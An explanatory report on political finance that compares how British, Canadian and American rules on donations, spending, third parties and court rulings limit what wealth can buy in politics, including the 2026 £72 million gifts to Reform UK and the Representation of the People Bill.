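# How electoral and legal institutions change what money can buy in politics

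## What does it mean to convert money into political power?

Political finance is the money that pays for parties, election campaigns and efforts to influence government. Democracies need it because parties have to hire staff, print leaflets and buy advertising. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that tracks political finance rules, finds regulations on funding, spending and oversight in almost all of the 181 countries in its database. But the rules differ widely, and so does what a rich person can get out of politics under them.

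Political power here means the ability to change who holds public office, what the laws are, or how officials apply them. The conversion rate is how much of that power an actor gains for a given sum of money, through a given channel in a given system. It resembles a currency exchange rate, but no one publishes it and political power has no standard unit. The gain might be votes, a seat in parliament, two lines in a tax bill, or a faster permit.

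Whether money converts into political power at all is a question for evidence to settle. Ansolabehere (2013) wrote in *What Is the Place of Corporate Money in Democratic Politics?* that empirical political scientists ask under what conditions money becomes power, rather than assuming that it is power. Institutions make up a large part of those conditions, and the way to see their effect is to compare countries. Researchers have done rather little of this. In *Campaign Finance*, Weschle (2023) reviewed a decade of articles on the subject in seven leading journals and found that more than two thirds dealt with the United States.

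### The channels

The most familiar way to turn money into political power is to donate to a party or candidate. The main alternative at election time is independent spending, in which someone other than a party or candidate spends money on the election without coordinating with them. In British and Canadian law, a third party is a person or group that campaigns in an election without standing in it. The best-known kind of independent spender in the United States is the super PAC, a political action committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates.

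Firms also lobby between elections, paying people to put their case to legislators and officials, often over the wording of a single provision. An owner of newspapers or television channels can choose the editors, and through them what the public hears about. Bribery buys an official's decision outright, usually about how to apply a rule. When private actors pay to shape the laws and rules themselves, it is called state capture.

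A rich person can also take office instead of working through intermediaries. *Billionaire Politicians* (Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts, 2023) traced the political careers of people on the Forbes list of billionaires. The researchers' summary on an LSE blog, *More than one in ten global billionaires have pursued political office* (2023), reports that 242 of 2,072 had sought or held a formal position, and only eight of those had tried without ever succeeding. The rate is much higher in autocracies than in democracies. ScienceBlog reported that the researchers found no sign that any of Japan's 33 billionaires or Australia's 32 had made the attempt. The researchers suggested that wealth needs more protection under an autocrat and that democracies offer quieter routes to influence. These are conjectures about motive, but if they are right, billionaires may still influence a parliament that has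 no billionaires in it.

In *The Political Power of Firms*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2025) add to this list charitable gifts to causes that a legislator favours, jobs for former officials, and the votes of a firm's own employees. They tried to put a dollar value on each tool and sum them for the large American companies in the S&P 500. For 2015–16 the total averaged about $7 million a firm, or roughly 0.05 per cent of revenue. That is tiny compared with an advertising budget, but not far below the median pay of the index's chief executives.

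*Money in Politics* (2012), a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Political Philosophy*, distinguishes four mechanisms of influence: money for votes, money as gatekeeper to the agenda, money as a means of shaping opinion, and money as independent power. The last requires no political payment, so campaign finance law does not reach it. For example, a government may drop a tax because a large employer would otherwise move abroad.

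### What institutions can change

Institutions can alter what a unit of money buys, how much of it an actor may lawfully use, the risk of punishment for using more, and how long the gain lasts. Arguments about money in politics often fail to separate these effects, and a reform that improves one may leave the others unchanged.

What a unit of money buys depends partly on the number of veto points, which are the offices or bodies whose consent a policy change requires. Someone seeking a tax exemption needs to win over only one minister if that minister can grant it alone, but many more people if two chambers and a president must all consent. What a unit buys also depends on how much money is already being spent. In *The Heterogeneous Price of a Vote*, Bekkouche, Cagé and Dewitte (2020) found decreasing returns in French and British parliamentary elections, so that an extra euro moved fewer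 votes where candidates already spent heavily. A spending limit should therefore cut off the least effective money first, so that the average remaining unit buys more than before.

The ceiling is the largest sum an actor can lawfully put through a channel, regardless of what each unit buys. In Britain, the ceiling fell while the conversion rate, or what each pound buys, may have risen. The economists Cagé and Dewitte assembled candidates' accounts from 40 general elections between 1857 and 2017. Total candidate spending fell from as much as 20,000 times the average adult income in the nineteenth century to about 500 times in recent years. This was largely because Parliament introduced spending limits and then tightened them, but the limits don't explain the whole fall, since the average candidate in recent elections has spent only a third of what the law allows. Over the same period, the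 link between a candidate's share of spending and share of the vote grew stronger, peaking in the last three decades of the twentieth century before it weakened. Most of this evidence is correlational, but the spread of local radio in the 1970s and of broadband in the 2000s provided natural experiments. In both cases, spending and votes moved together more closely where the new medium had arrived.

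A weakly enforced limit works more like a price. If the fine for an illegal donation is 100,000 and the chance of detection is one in ten, the donor's expected cost is 10,000, a negligible sum for a billionaire. Many systems fall short on enforcement. According to the OECD's *Anti-Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026), the organisation's mostly rich member countries meet on average 76 per cent of its criteria for written rules on political finance, but only 58 per cent of its criteria for practice. Every party filed its campaign accounts on time for the last two election cycles in just 39 per cent of these countries. Much of the lateness seems to come from administrative error, and filing is also a modest test. Ukraine, Britain and the United States each meet all four reporting criteria that the OECD tabulates.

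Political gains also differ in how long they last. A donor who helps a friendly minister into office loses the benefit when the minister loses the seat. A clause in a statute lasts until a new majority repeals it. Some gains outlast the measure that produced them. In 2004, for example, the United States Congress gave multinational companies a tax holiday, a temporary low rate on profits they brought home from abroad, and the companies kept their savings after it ended. Ownership of a former state company can last even longer, unless a later government or court takes it back.

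### The rules

A contribution limit legally caps what one donor may give to a party, candidate or campaign group, and a spending limit caps what any of these may spend in a set period. According to International IDEA's *Political Finance Database*, spending limits are meant to "limit the advantage of political parties with more access to money". Of the 118 free or partly free countries that Weschle surveyed, about 65 per cent limit spending by candidates and 45 per cent limit spending by parties.

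Eligibility rules determine who is a permissible donor, meaning a person or body that the law allows to give political money. An important difference between these rules is whether they allow donations from artificial persons, which are legal entities such as companies, unions and associations. Roughly 60 per cent of the countries Weschle studies let companies and unions donate.

Disclosure rules require parties, candidates and sometimes third parties to report what they received or spent. Voters and investigators can use the reports to trace who paid for what, but the rules don't limit how much anyone gives or spends.

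Public funding is state money for parties or candidates, provided as grants, refunds, matching funds or vouchers. It gives parties an income that does not depend on donors. Its share of party income varies. In Britain, the state provided only 9 per cent of party income between 2002 and 2017, according to a study cited in *How might a cap on donations affect political party income* (Ryan, 2026).

### How the limits combine

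A hypothetical example shows why contribution limits and spending limits have different effects. A donor with a fortune of 1 billion wants to help one party at one election. The law may limit the party's spending to 30 million, each donor's contribution to 2,000, both, or neither. The most this donor can give towards the campaign is the smallest of the donor's fortune and whichever limits apply.

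| Rules in force | Most the donor can supply | Share of the fortune | Most the party can spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1 billion | 100% | No legal maximum |
| Spending limit only | 30 million | 3% | 30 million |
| Contribution limit only | 2,000 | 0.0002% | No legal maximum |
| Both limits | 2,000 | 0.0002% | 30 million |

If the only rule is a spending limit of 30 million, a donor with 1 billion can pay for a party's entire campaign and still have 970 million left. The limit makes the contest more even, because rival parties have some chance of matching 30 million but not 1 billion, though the donor's party still owes its whole budget to one person.

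If the law limits contributions but not spending, the donor's fortune hardly matters to the party. The party can still spend as much as it collects, and if a million people each gave the maximum, it would have 2 billion. Money still matters in the campaign, but the advantage goes to whoever can recruit the most donors.

When both limits apply, the party needs 30,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 15,000 donors, each giving the maximum, to fill its budget. The billionaire can be one of them. To bring in more, the billionaire has to persuade other people to give their own money, or break the law by passing funds through them.

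This illustration makes the rules look more effective than they are. A spending limit covers a set period, so a party might save a larger gift and use it for staff or research between elections. A more serious problem is that the table covers only one channel. Under the contribution limit, the donor still has 999,998,000 to use elsewhere, and if the law doesn't restrict independent spending, all of it can go into advertisements for the same party. The United States comes close to this. Bombardini and Trebbi report that a corporate PAC may donate at most $5,000 to a candidate, and they give an estimate of about $288 million for Elon Musk's political spending in the 2024 presidential election.

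### Why there is no single measured rate

Estimates of the return on political money vary widely. According to Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, the 2004 tax holiday yielded more than $220 for every $1 that firms had spent lobbying for it. Kang (2015), in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, followed 538 energy policies through the Congress of 2007–8 and estimated that lobbying changed the average policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points, as supporters and opponents partly cancelled each other out. Because the policies were so valuable, Kang still put the average return at 137 to 152 per cent. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch compared the share prices of firms whose favoured candidates had barely won with those of firms whose candidates had barely lost. They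 found no detectable gain across nearly 19,000 elections.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The tax holiday was a lobbying success picked out afterwards, and its benefit happened to appear in company accounts. Mazza, who co-wrote the tax holiday study, warned in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009) that the direct benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to estimate. Kang's average includes the failures. The share-price study rules out the idea that one more friendly politician typically transforms a company's fortunes, but it can't rule out effects smaller than 0.3 per cent of a firm's value. For a company worth $10 billion, that threshold is $30 million, which would be a very large return on a few thousand dollars.

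The price of a vote varies as much as the price of a favour, even though votes are easier to count. Bekkouche and colleagues estimate that an additional vote cost a party between €2 and €93, depending on the party, the year and the country, with extreme parties paying up to ten times as much as others. Even within France, Bekkouche and Cagé (2018) estimate in *The Price of a Vote* that a vote cost about €6 in legislative elections and €32 in municipal ones.

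Influence is hard to measure partly because, unlike spending, it often leaves no record. A donor's reward may be a sentence that a committee drops from a bill or a proposal that never reaches the agenda, and Weschle points out that a study of recorded votes would miss both. Bombardini and Trebbi add that if a legislator backs down because a company might fund a challenger, the company never has to spend the money, so there is no payment to measure.

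Donors also choose likely winners, which makes money look more powerful than it is. Brown (2009), in *Campaign spending and spurious correlations*, found that candidates for governor gained far fewer votes from spending their own money than from spending money raised from others. Both kinds of money buy the same advertising, but outside donors favor candidates who are already viable, so a large campaign fund reflects popularity as well as adding to it. Simply comparing rich campaigns with poor ones therefore overstates how many votes money buys.

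### Five countries, and a hypothetical actor

Britain has limited candidates' election spending since 1883 and parties' since 2000, but as of August 2026 it had never limited donations, according to Ryan. Canada limits both what campaigns spend and what each person may give. The United States limits donations to candidates, but since 1976 its Supreme Court has treated limits on campaign spending as a breach of free speech. In the 1990s, a weak Russian state sold major industries to a handful of oligarchs, business owners whose wealth gave them direct influence over state decisions. That influence in turn protected their wealth. In Ukraine, oligarchs kept television channels and allied members of parliament for decades, even as elections repeatedly changed the government.

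Wealth is AI-held when an AI system decides in practice how it is used, no matter who legally owns it. This is distinct from the wealth of AI companies and their human owners, who can already use every channel open to other rich people.

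## How do Britain and Canada limit political money, and what do they leave open?

Britain limits what parties spend at elections, but a permissible donor can give a party any amount. Canada also limits spending, caps each donor's contributions at a small sum, and bars companies and unions from giving to parties. Both countries restrict what third parties spend during campaigns, so a billionaire can't lawfully run a private campaign on the scale of a party's. The two systems differ most in the years between elections, when spending limits don't apply.

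### Britain's limits on spending

Britain's Parliament first limited candidates' spending in 1883. At the 2024 general election, a candidate could spend £11,390 plus 8p for each registered voter in an urban seat, or 12p in a rural one. The limit was therefore about £20,000 in a rural seat with 73,000 voters. It covers only the last few weeks before polling day. If a parliament runs for nearly its full term, a second limit applies to the preceding months.

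British parties' national spending had no limit until the Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000. In *Evidence to the Public Bill Committee*, the political scientist Power (2026) traces the limit to a 1998 inquiry by the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an official adviser on ethics in public office. The committee found that the parties were trying to outspend each other on advertising and had turned to very large donors to pay for it. Jack Straw, then home secretary, told Parliament in 1999 that the limit should be well below what the two main parties had spent in 1997.

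The limit applies to the full 365 days before a general election, even one called early, and rises with the number of seats a party contests. For a party standing in all 650 seats, the limit was £19.5 million until 2023, when the Conservative government raised it by 80 per cent to £35.1 million. Ministers called this an adjustment for inflation. Power objects that several reviews had recommended a lower limit and none, to Power's knowledge, had recommended a higher one. The Conservatives could also usually expect to gain from a higher limit. Labour spent about £30 million on the 2024 election and the Conservatives about £24 million, both above the old limit. Power puts total spending at that election at £94.5 million, the most since 1997.

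Third parties face much lower limits. Under the rules in force in 2024, a third party could spend up to £586,548 in England over the regulated year and about £762,000 across the whole United Kingdom, roughly 2 per cent of what a party could spend. In the final weeks it may spend only £700 for or against a particular candidate. The limit was £5 when Phyllis Bowman, an anti-abortion campaigner, was prosecuted after distributing leaflets about candidates' views in 1992. In *Bowman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that such a low limit breached freedom of expression. Parliament then raised it to £500, and later to £700.

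Britain also bans paid political advertising on television and radio, and gives the main parties free broadcasts instead. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban by nine votes to eight, after a challenge by Animal Defenders International, a campaign group that wanted to run a television advertisement about the treatment of primates. The ban spares every party a large expense, but it doesn't cover the internet, where much political advertising now runs. UK Parliament's *Amendment 223 to Representation of the People Bill*, which Lord Doyle has tabled in the House of Lords, would extend the ban to services such as YouTube and to smart speakers.

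### No general limit on donations

The 1998 inquiry considered and rejected a limit on donations. It expected that spending limits and disclosure "should remove the need for any cap on donations", because a party that couldn't spend more would have less reason to seek further donations.

That argument depends on the spending limit covering most of what parties do, but a party can spend as much as it likes outside the regulated year. Power lists consultants, strategic research, purchases of personal data and A/B tests, which compare how people respond to different versions of a message, as examples of such spending. A party can build a campaign in the early years of a parliament and then, once the limit applies, pay only to run it. Even during the regulated year, staff pay does not count towards the national limit.

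In its argument, the committee also addressed how much money parties would need in total, but not how many people it would come from. A spending limit does not stop one donor from paying for everything a party spends under it, as in the previous section's example of a hypothetical billionaire.

Britain's remaining rules cover who may give and what parties must disclose. Individual donors must be on a British electoral register, and companies must be registered and do business in the country. Unions and other associations may also give. Parties must report gifts above £11,180, which Power calls the highest threshold among comparable countries by some margin; Canada's is about £110. The Committee on Standards in Public Life changed its mind about capping donations. According to its *Reforming party funding arrangements* (2021), its 2011 inquiry found that all the major parties relied on a small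 number of individuals, unions and other organisations, and that every party leader had to spend time asking them for money. The committee then proposed a £10,000 cap, along with some additional state funding.

### Two gifts of £36 million

In the summer of 2026, Christopher Harborne and Ben Delo, who had both made their fortunes in cryptocurrency, each gave £36 million to Reform UK, the party led by Nigel Farage. British parties received £81.6 million from donors in the third quarter of the year, including £72 million from these two men, according to figures that the Electoral Commission, the political finance regulator, published in December (Geoghegan, *Donations cap time?*, 2026). The Conservatives raised £3.4 million, Labour £3.2 million and the Liberal Democrats £1.2 million. Including public money, parties received £87 million in the quarter. They had received £64.8 million in the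 whole of 2025 (Electoral Commission, *Political parties accept almost £65m in donations in 2025*, 2026).

Either gift alone would cover a party's national spending limit for the regulated year, with £900,000 left over. Together, the gifts equal about three quarters of what everyone spent at the last general election (McKeon 2026, *Donations cap to be debated in wake of £72 million Reform gifts*).

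Reform can still spend the other half before the regulated year begins. If the next general election is held in the summer of 2029, the latest it can be, the party will have about two years to spend as much as it likes on offices, data, staff and advertising. The gifts were possible because Britain doesn't cap donations to parties. It is unknown how many votes the money will win or what either donor might get in return.

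They also make Reform unusually dependent on two people. Harborne and Delo supplied more than 99 per cent of what the party took in that quarter. The rest came to about £350,000, most of it from sponsorship. In the same quarter Reform returned nine donations from impermissible donors, including £30,000 from a Romanian crypto investor. Accepting the pair's gifts and returning the other nine were both consistent with the rules, since a donor's eligibility doesn't depend on the size of the gift.

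### The Rycroft Review and the Representation of the People Bill

The government was already changing the rules when the gifts arrived, but its concern was foreign money. In December 2025 it had asked Philip Rycroft, a former senior civil servant, to examine foreign financial interference in British politics. Rycroft (2026) concluded in *The Rycroft Review* that the interference was persistent but its impact was still confined to the margins of political life. He thought the law should change anyway, because the risk was growing and public suspicion is itself damaging.

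The review's first recommendation was an annual cap on donations from British voters who live abroad. A 2022 Act had ended the rule that people lost their vote after 15 years away, which raised the number of potential overseas voters from about 1.4 million to 3 million. Anyone on the register may donate. Rycroft argued that the source of overseas voters' money is harder to trace. The review also called it unfair that wealthy people could choose to have their wealth taxed abroad and still make "potentially game-changing donations" at home. It suggested a cap of £100,000 to £300,000 a year, and the government chose £100,000.

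The tax argument applies only to people who live abroad, but a donation can have a major effect wherever the donor lives. The Rycroft review's terms of reference covered foreign money, so the review did not recommend a cap for all donors.

Ministers wanted to prevent a rush of donations before the law changed, so the UK Government's *Cap on donations from overseas electors and ban on crypto donations* announced on 25 March 2026 that the cap would apply to donations made from that day, even though Parliament had not yet passed it. Once the law is in force, parties will have 30 days to return anything above the cap. Overseas electors could still have avoided the cap by moving back to Britain, so in July the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *The Rycroft Review* (2026) announced that those who return will stay under it until they have been back for a full calendar year.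 This rule also applies from 25 March. For people who move to Britain without having been registered as overseas electors, a similar cap applies only to donations made after the July document was published.

Reform recorded accepting both gifts that make up the £72 million on 4 July, and ministers announced the extension on 6 July. Geoghegan reports that Harborne moved to Thailand in the 1990s and had reportedly registered to vote in Hampshire again by this summer. Delo had lived in Hong Kong from 2012 and said in April that he was returning so that he could keep funding Reform. If either man was registered as an overseas elector before returning, the residency rule could apply to his gift, and Reform would have to return almost all of it. If he was not registered, the gift came two days too early for the extension to apply. Farage and Reform have repeatedly said that the donations were lawful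 when made.

The bill also bans donations in cryptoassets, again from 25 March 2026. The government's clause, in Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026), treats any such gift as coming from an impermissible donor, so the party has to refuse it. Rycroft recommended a pause rather than a permanent ban, and accepted that donors could still sell their crypto and give the proceeds. Bank checks would at least apply to that money. The government has since promised to make large donors declare whether their money was converted from crypto.

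Companies needed a separate rule because existing law lets a shell company with hardly any real business give without limit. Under the bill's original tests, described in the UK Government's *Political finance* (2026), a company would need its headquarters in Britain, British owners and enough revenue to cover the donation. But revenue is a weak test, since a company can have large sales and no profit. Power and the Electoral Commission also pointed out that the limit applied separately to each recipient, so a company with £1 million in revenue could have given £1 million to every party and candidate. Rycroft wanted to replace revenue with post-tax profit and to count a company's gifts together. The government accepted the recommendation and promised a profit test measured over five years. This deals with shell companies, but a genuine business with £50 million in profit could still give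 tens of millions.

Some gaps in the rules for third parties will remain for now. A third party that spends less than £10,000 in the regulated year can take money from anyone, including foreign donors, and no third party has to report its campaign spending outside regulated periods. The government has promised only to consult on these rules, because it worries about burdening ordinary campaign groups.

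On 2 September the government voted down a proposal in the House of Commons that would have required ministers to publish plans for a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, to consider whether to cap donations and at what level. Many people described the proposal as a general cap, but the text published with the Liberal Democrats' *Lib Dems warn Burnham must “walk the walk” on cleaning up politics* shows that it required only the plans for an inquiry. The bill finished its passage through the Commons that day, nine days before the first of the £36 million gifts became public. According to Unlock Democracy's *Democracy campaigners warn of missed opportunities* (2026), the minister closing the debate said the prime minister was determined to tackle "UK-based mega-donors" and promised new work across government. A few days earlier the government had also written to the Electoral Commission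 about a review of spending limits.

The bill is now in the House of Lords. *Loose ends* (Kambo, 2026) reported on 26 November that peers would examine the political finance clauses in committee over the following weeks, and that the government had already tabled almost 300 amendments to its own bill. The Labour peer Lord Blunkett has tabled an amendment to cap donations from people who live in Britain as well.

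### The argument over a general cap

A cap on how much each donor can give would keep a party from depending on one or two people. It would apply all year, so parties could not avoid it by spending early. It would also cover money that donors obtained honestly in Britain, which most of the current bill does not restrict. Power proposes an immediate "democracy backstop" of £1 million a year, followed by a study of how far the cap could fall before parties needed more state funding.

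Britain has come close to capping political donations several times. In 2007 a review by Hayden Phillips, a retired civil servant, suggested a cap of £50,000. The Conservatives, Labour and the Liberal Democrats all promised some kind of cap in their 2010 and 2015 manifestos. Power attributes the failure of talks between the parties to disagreements over whether a cap should cover trade unions and who would replace the lost income.

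People disagree about unions partly because a union's payment can be counted either as one large gift from an organisation or as many small gifts from its members. About 10 per cent of Labour's resources come from affiliation fees paid by unions and socialist societies, according to Transparency International UK's *How are political parties and politicians funded*. A cap would cut deeply into Labour's income if each payment counted as one gift, but might hardly affect it if each counted as many. The Conservatives are vulnerable for a different reason, which is their reliance on large private donations. Between 2014 and 2023, they received over half of their income from private donations large enough to report and less than 5 per cent from membership fees, whereas Labour received almost a third from its members.

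Modelling gives rough estimates of the lost income. Ryan concluded from two exercises, by the Electoral Commission and the campaign group Transparency International UK, that a broad cap would have substantially reduced party income in the run-up to the 2024 election. The Conservatives and Labour would have lost most. Reform would have been affected about as much, but only in 2024 and 2025. A cap would have noticeably affected other parties only if it was below £100,000 a year.

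These models apply a cap to past donations, which requires a guess about what donors would have done instead. Transparency International UK's *Cap donations* assumes that donors would have spread as much of the excess as they could over the next five years, so under a £100,000 cap, a single gift of £36 million becomes at most £600,000. But the donor might instead stop giving, ask relatives to give as well, or spend the money on a think tank or a newspaper. Parties might also work harder to find small donors. Ryan warns that the models can't reliably predict any of this, so they are better at showing which parties are exposed to a cap than how much each would lose.

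The objection about income therefore grows stronger as the cap gets lower. A cap of £10,000 would force most large parties to rebuild their finances, and the committee that proposed it in 2011 accepted that the state would have to pay more. Rycroft saw no public or political appetite for more state funding. A cap of £1 million would still have cut the £72 million to £2 million, while leaving nearly every other donor unaffected. Transparency International UK argues that parties could campaign effectively under a £50,000 cap without more public money, provided that Parliament also lowered the spending limit. That is plausible, since parties that are allowed to spend less need less income, but Parliament would have to reverse the 2023 increase in the limit.

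Defenders of the present system see donating as a form of participation and argue that private funding keeps parties from depending on the state. They could add that a cap passed now would mainly affect one opposition party, just after it had received the largest gifts in the country. It is fair to worry about a government writing the rules for its rivals, though that worry applies equally to the Conservatives' decision to raise the spending limit before an election. The participation argument is a much stronger reason to let people donate than to let one person give 11 times as much as Labour raised from all its donors that quarter.

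Evasion is a more practical concern. A cap on individuals achieves little if the same person can give again through several companies, so the law would need to count all those gifts together or bar companies from donating. The cap would also need credible penalties. The government plans to raise the Electoral Commission's maximum fine to £500,000, which is 1.4 per cent of a £36 million gift, although parties would also forfeit money from impermissible donors.

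### Canada's limit on each donor

Canada has limited election spending since 1974, and since 2007 it has barred companies, unions and other organisations from donating to federal parties and candidates. Individual donors must be citizens or permanent residents. In 2026, a donor may give up to 1,775 Canadian dollars (a little under £1,000) to each party, and the same again in total to that party's candidates and local associations. The Canada Elections Act raises these limits by $25 every January. A candidate can put no more than $5,000 of their own money into their campaign.

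Canada's limit of $1,775 is low enough to avoid some of Britain's difficulties. Canadian citizens who live abroad can also donate, and Parliament has not needed a residency test because a donation of that size is no more dangerous from abroad than from within Canada. The limit applies every year, so a party that wants to spend heavily between elections has to pay for it with small donations.

Canada also limits spending. A party's limit depends on how many voters live in the districts it contests. At the April 2025 general election, a party running in every district could spend roughly $36 million, which is close to the British figure before converting currencies. A typical candidate could spend roughly $130,000, several times as much as a British candidate. A Canadian party would need about 20,000 people giving the maximum to reach its national spending limit, while a British party could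 reach its limit with a single donor.

Public money helps Canadian parties cope with the low cap on donations. Someone who gives $400 gets $300 back as a tax credit, and the state refunds half the election expenses of any party that wins at least 2 per cent of the vote. Parties also used to receive an annual payment for each vote they had won. The Conservative government phased this out by 2015, and the parties have managed without it. Canada's example suggests that parties can survive a very low cap, though with more public support than British parties now get.

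Donors have sometimes evaded the limits by using other people's names. Between 2004 and 2011, managers at the engineering company SNC-Lavalin had employees donate about $118,000 to federal parties and candidates and then repaid them. A former executive pleaded guilty in 2018 and paid a $2,000 fine. The fine was trivial, as was the amount donated by British standards. Such a scheme needs many participants, any of whom could become a witness.

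Canadian law restricts rich people least when they give to third parties. A person, company or union may give a third party any amount, provided the money is not foreign, but the law limits what the third party spends. In the five-week campaign of 2025, each third party could spend up to $602,700 nationally, and no more than $5,166 of that in any one district. The Act forbids a group to split into several to multiply its limit. When an election takes place on its scheduled date in October, a separate limit also applies from 30 June until the campaign begins. The 2025 election came early, so third parties could spend without limit until the campaign began.

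In 2024, Canada's government introduced Bill C-65, which would have required most third parties to pay for their election activities with money from individual citizens and permanent residents, and would have banned contributions in cryptoassets. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session.

### Harper and Working Families

Limits on third parties restrict political speech, and the Supreme Court of Canada has twice ruled on when that is acceptable. The first challenge came from Stephen Harper, who then led a conservative campaign group and later became prime minister. The law at the time let a third party spend up to $150,000 nationally on election advertising, and up to $3,000 in any one district.

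In *Harper v. Canada* (2004), the court upheld these limits by six votes to three. All the judges agreed that the limits infringed freedom of expression, so the government had to justify them. The majority accepted its justification, which rested on what Canadian courts call the egalitarian model of elections. On this view, wealth is the main obstacle to equal participation. If a few rich groups can buy most of the advertising, other people may still be free to speak but have little chance of being heard, and voters hear one side of the argument. Limits on third parties also protect the limits on parties, since a party's wealthy supporters could otherwise spend on its behalf.

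The evidence of harm was thin, and the judges disagreed about how much that mattered. No study proved that third-party advertising had distorted a Canadian election. The majority held that such harm is hard to measure and that Parliament could act on a reasonable fear of it. The dissenters thought this standard was too lenient. They noted that a single full-page advertisement in the country's major newspapers would cost about $425,000, almost three times the national limit. In their view, the law went well beyond preventing the rich from dominating and left ordinary citizens unable to reach a national audience except through a party.

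However, the majority held that a limit would breach the right to vote if it were so strict that voters could no longer hear from third parties. The Canadian constitution guarantees that right, which the court reads as a right to take part in elections in a meaningful and informed way. The majority upheld the federal limits because they left room for a modest national campaign.

That condition decided *Ontario v. Working Families* in March 2025. Working Families, a coalition of unions, had campaigned against Ontario's Progressive Conservatives. The province limited third parties to $600,000 in political advertising over the six months before an election campaign. In 2021 a Progressive Conservative government extended the period to 12 months without changing the amount. After a judge struck this down as a breach of free expression, the government passed it again using the constitution's notwithstanding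 clause, which lets a legislature override certain rights for five years at a time. The clause does not apply to the right to vote, so the unions relied on that right.

They won by five votes to four. The majority compared the limits on third parties and political parties. Third parties had to make a fixed sum last the whole year, while political parties could spend any amount on advertising in the first six months and up to $1 million in the last six. The court held that a spending law breaches the right to vote if it gives any participant, including a political party, a disproportionate voice.

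*Harper* remains good law, and the 2025 ruling in *Working Families* left the federal limits in place, but it changed what a government has to show. In *Harper*, the court was concerned that wealthy outsiders would drown out everyone else, and it gave Parliament wide latitude to prevent that. In *Working Families*, the court recognised that a governing party can use the same kind of law to quiet its opponents. A limit is now easier to defend if it is generous enough for a real campaign and binds parties and third parties over the same period.

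### The gap each country leaves

| Rule | Britain | Canada (federal, in Canadian dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Most a person may give to a party in a year | No general limit; £100,000 for overseas electors if the bill passes | $1,775 |
| Companies and unions | May give to parties | May not give to parties |
| Party spending limit, standing in every seat | £35.1 million over 365 days | About $36 million over the 2025 campaign |
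| National spending limit for a third party | About £762,000 over 365 days | $602,700 over the 2025 campaign |
| Paid political advertising on television and radio | Banned | Allowed |

The largest gap in Britain's limits is in donations to parties. A resident billionaire can lawfully give a party more than it may spend on a general election, and the party can spend the rest in years when no limit applies. The 2026 bill narrows this gap for donors who live abroad, recent arrivals and companies without profits, but other wealthy residents can still give as much as before.

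In Canada the same billionaire can give a party almost nothing, but can still fund third parties or campaign alone in the months and years before an election. British law also allows this, but it is stricter on this point because it limits third parties for a full year before polling day, while Canada's limits last a few weeks, or a few months if the election comes on schedule.

Canada's rules leave outside groups free to advertise for longer than Britain's do, but they do more to stop a donor gaining a hold over a party. An advertising campaign in a year without an election may change what voters think of a carbon tax, but the party that benefits can ignore whoever paid for it. A party that has received nearly all its income from two people will find it much harder to ignore them.

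## What can wealth lawfully do in United States elections?

British law limits what a party may spend but not what a resident may give it, and American law does nearly the reverse. A donor with $36 million could give only $44,300 a year to the general account of the Democratic or Republican National Committee, though the committee could spend as much as it raised. The same donor could lawfully give the whole $36 million to a super PAC. Judges, more than legislators, produced this arrangement. Congress tried in the 1970s to limit both giving and spending, and the Supreme Court has been removing parts of that law ever since.

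### Giving and spending

Congress rewrote the Federal Election Campaign Act in 1974, after the Watergate investigation found apparent deals between donors and President Nixon's administration. Justice Elena Kagan described one in her dissent in the Supreme Court case *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). The administration had decided not to raise price supports for milk. Nixon reversed that decision after meeting dairy industry leaders, but made the announcement conditional on their reaffirming a $2 million pledge to his campaign. The 1974 law capped gifts to a candidate at $1,000 per election. It also limited what candidates could spend and what anyone else could spend independently to support them.

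In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court kept the limits on giving and struck down the limits on spending. Both restrict speech, which the First Amendment protects, but the Court thought a limit on giving restricted it much less. Someone who may give only $1,000 can still show support for a candidate, and very large gifts create a risk that the candidate will do official favours in return. A spending limit directly reduces how much a person can say and how many people will hear it. The Court also saw less risk of corruption in independent spending, because the candidate has not arranged it and may not find it helpful. If a supporter plans the spending with the candidate, it counts as a gift and the limits apply.

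The Court rejected equality as a reason for limits. It called the idea of restricting some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment", though Canada's Supreme Court accepted almost exactly that idea in *Harper*. American defenders of a limit therefore have to show that it prevents corruption, even if their real concern is that a few rich people pay for most of the advertising.

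### From *Citizens United* to *McCutcheon*

After *Buckley*, rich individuals could spend without limit, but companies and unions still could not use their own funds to campaign for or against federal candidates. *Citizens United v. FEC* ended that ban in January 2010. By five votes to four, the Court held that independent spending does not give rise to corruption, whoever pays for it. Researchers have since tested the ruling's effects by comparing states that had their own bans with states that did not.

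Later that year, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court in Washington applied the same reasoning to donations. SpeechNow.org, a group that planned to spend only independently, wanted to accept more than the $5,000 a year that the law allowed from each donor. The court reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can donations that fund only such spending. The decision essentially created the super PAC (Bangor Daily News, 2025). Other lower courts followed, and the Supreme Court has never reviewed the ruling.

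For a billionaire, *SpeechNow* probably matters more than the better-known *Citizens United*. Billionaires could already buy their own advertisements, but *SpeechNow* let them pool unlimited sums with other donors and companies in a permanent organisation with professional staff.

*McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014) removed the limit on what one person could give to all federal candidates and party committees combined, which had been $123,200 for 2013 and 2014. The limits on gifts to each recipient stayed, so a donor may now give the maximum to any number of candidates. Under the controlling opinion, Congress may act only against *quid pro quo* corruption, the direct exchange of an official act for money, and not against influence, access or gratitude.

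Under this narrow definition, Reform UK's reliance on two donors would count as corruption only if the party had sold them something.

### The 2026 ruling on parties

The distinction between giving and spending is hard to apply to parties, because a party and its candidates normally plan campaigns together. The law limited how much a party could spend in coordination with each candidate. In 2026 the limit for a national party was $65,300 for most House candidates, and between $130,600 and about $4.1 million for a Senate candidate, depending on the state. The main argument for these limits was that donors could otherwise evade the cap on gifts to candidates by giving a large sum to the party, which would then pay the candidate's bills. The Supreme Court accepted that argument in 2001.

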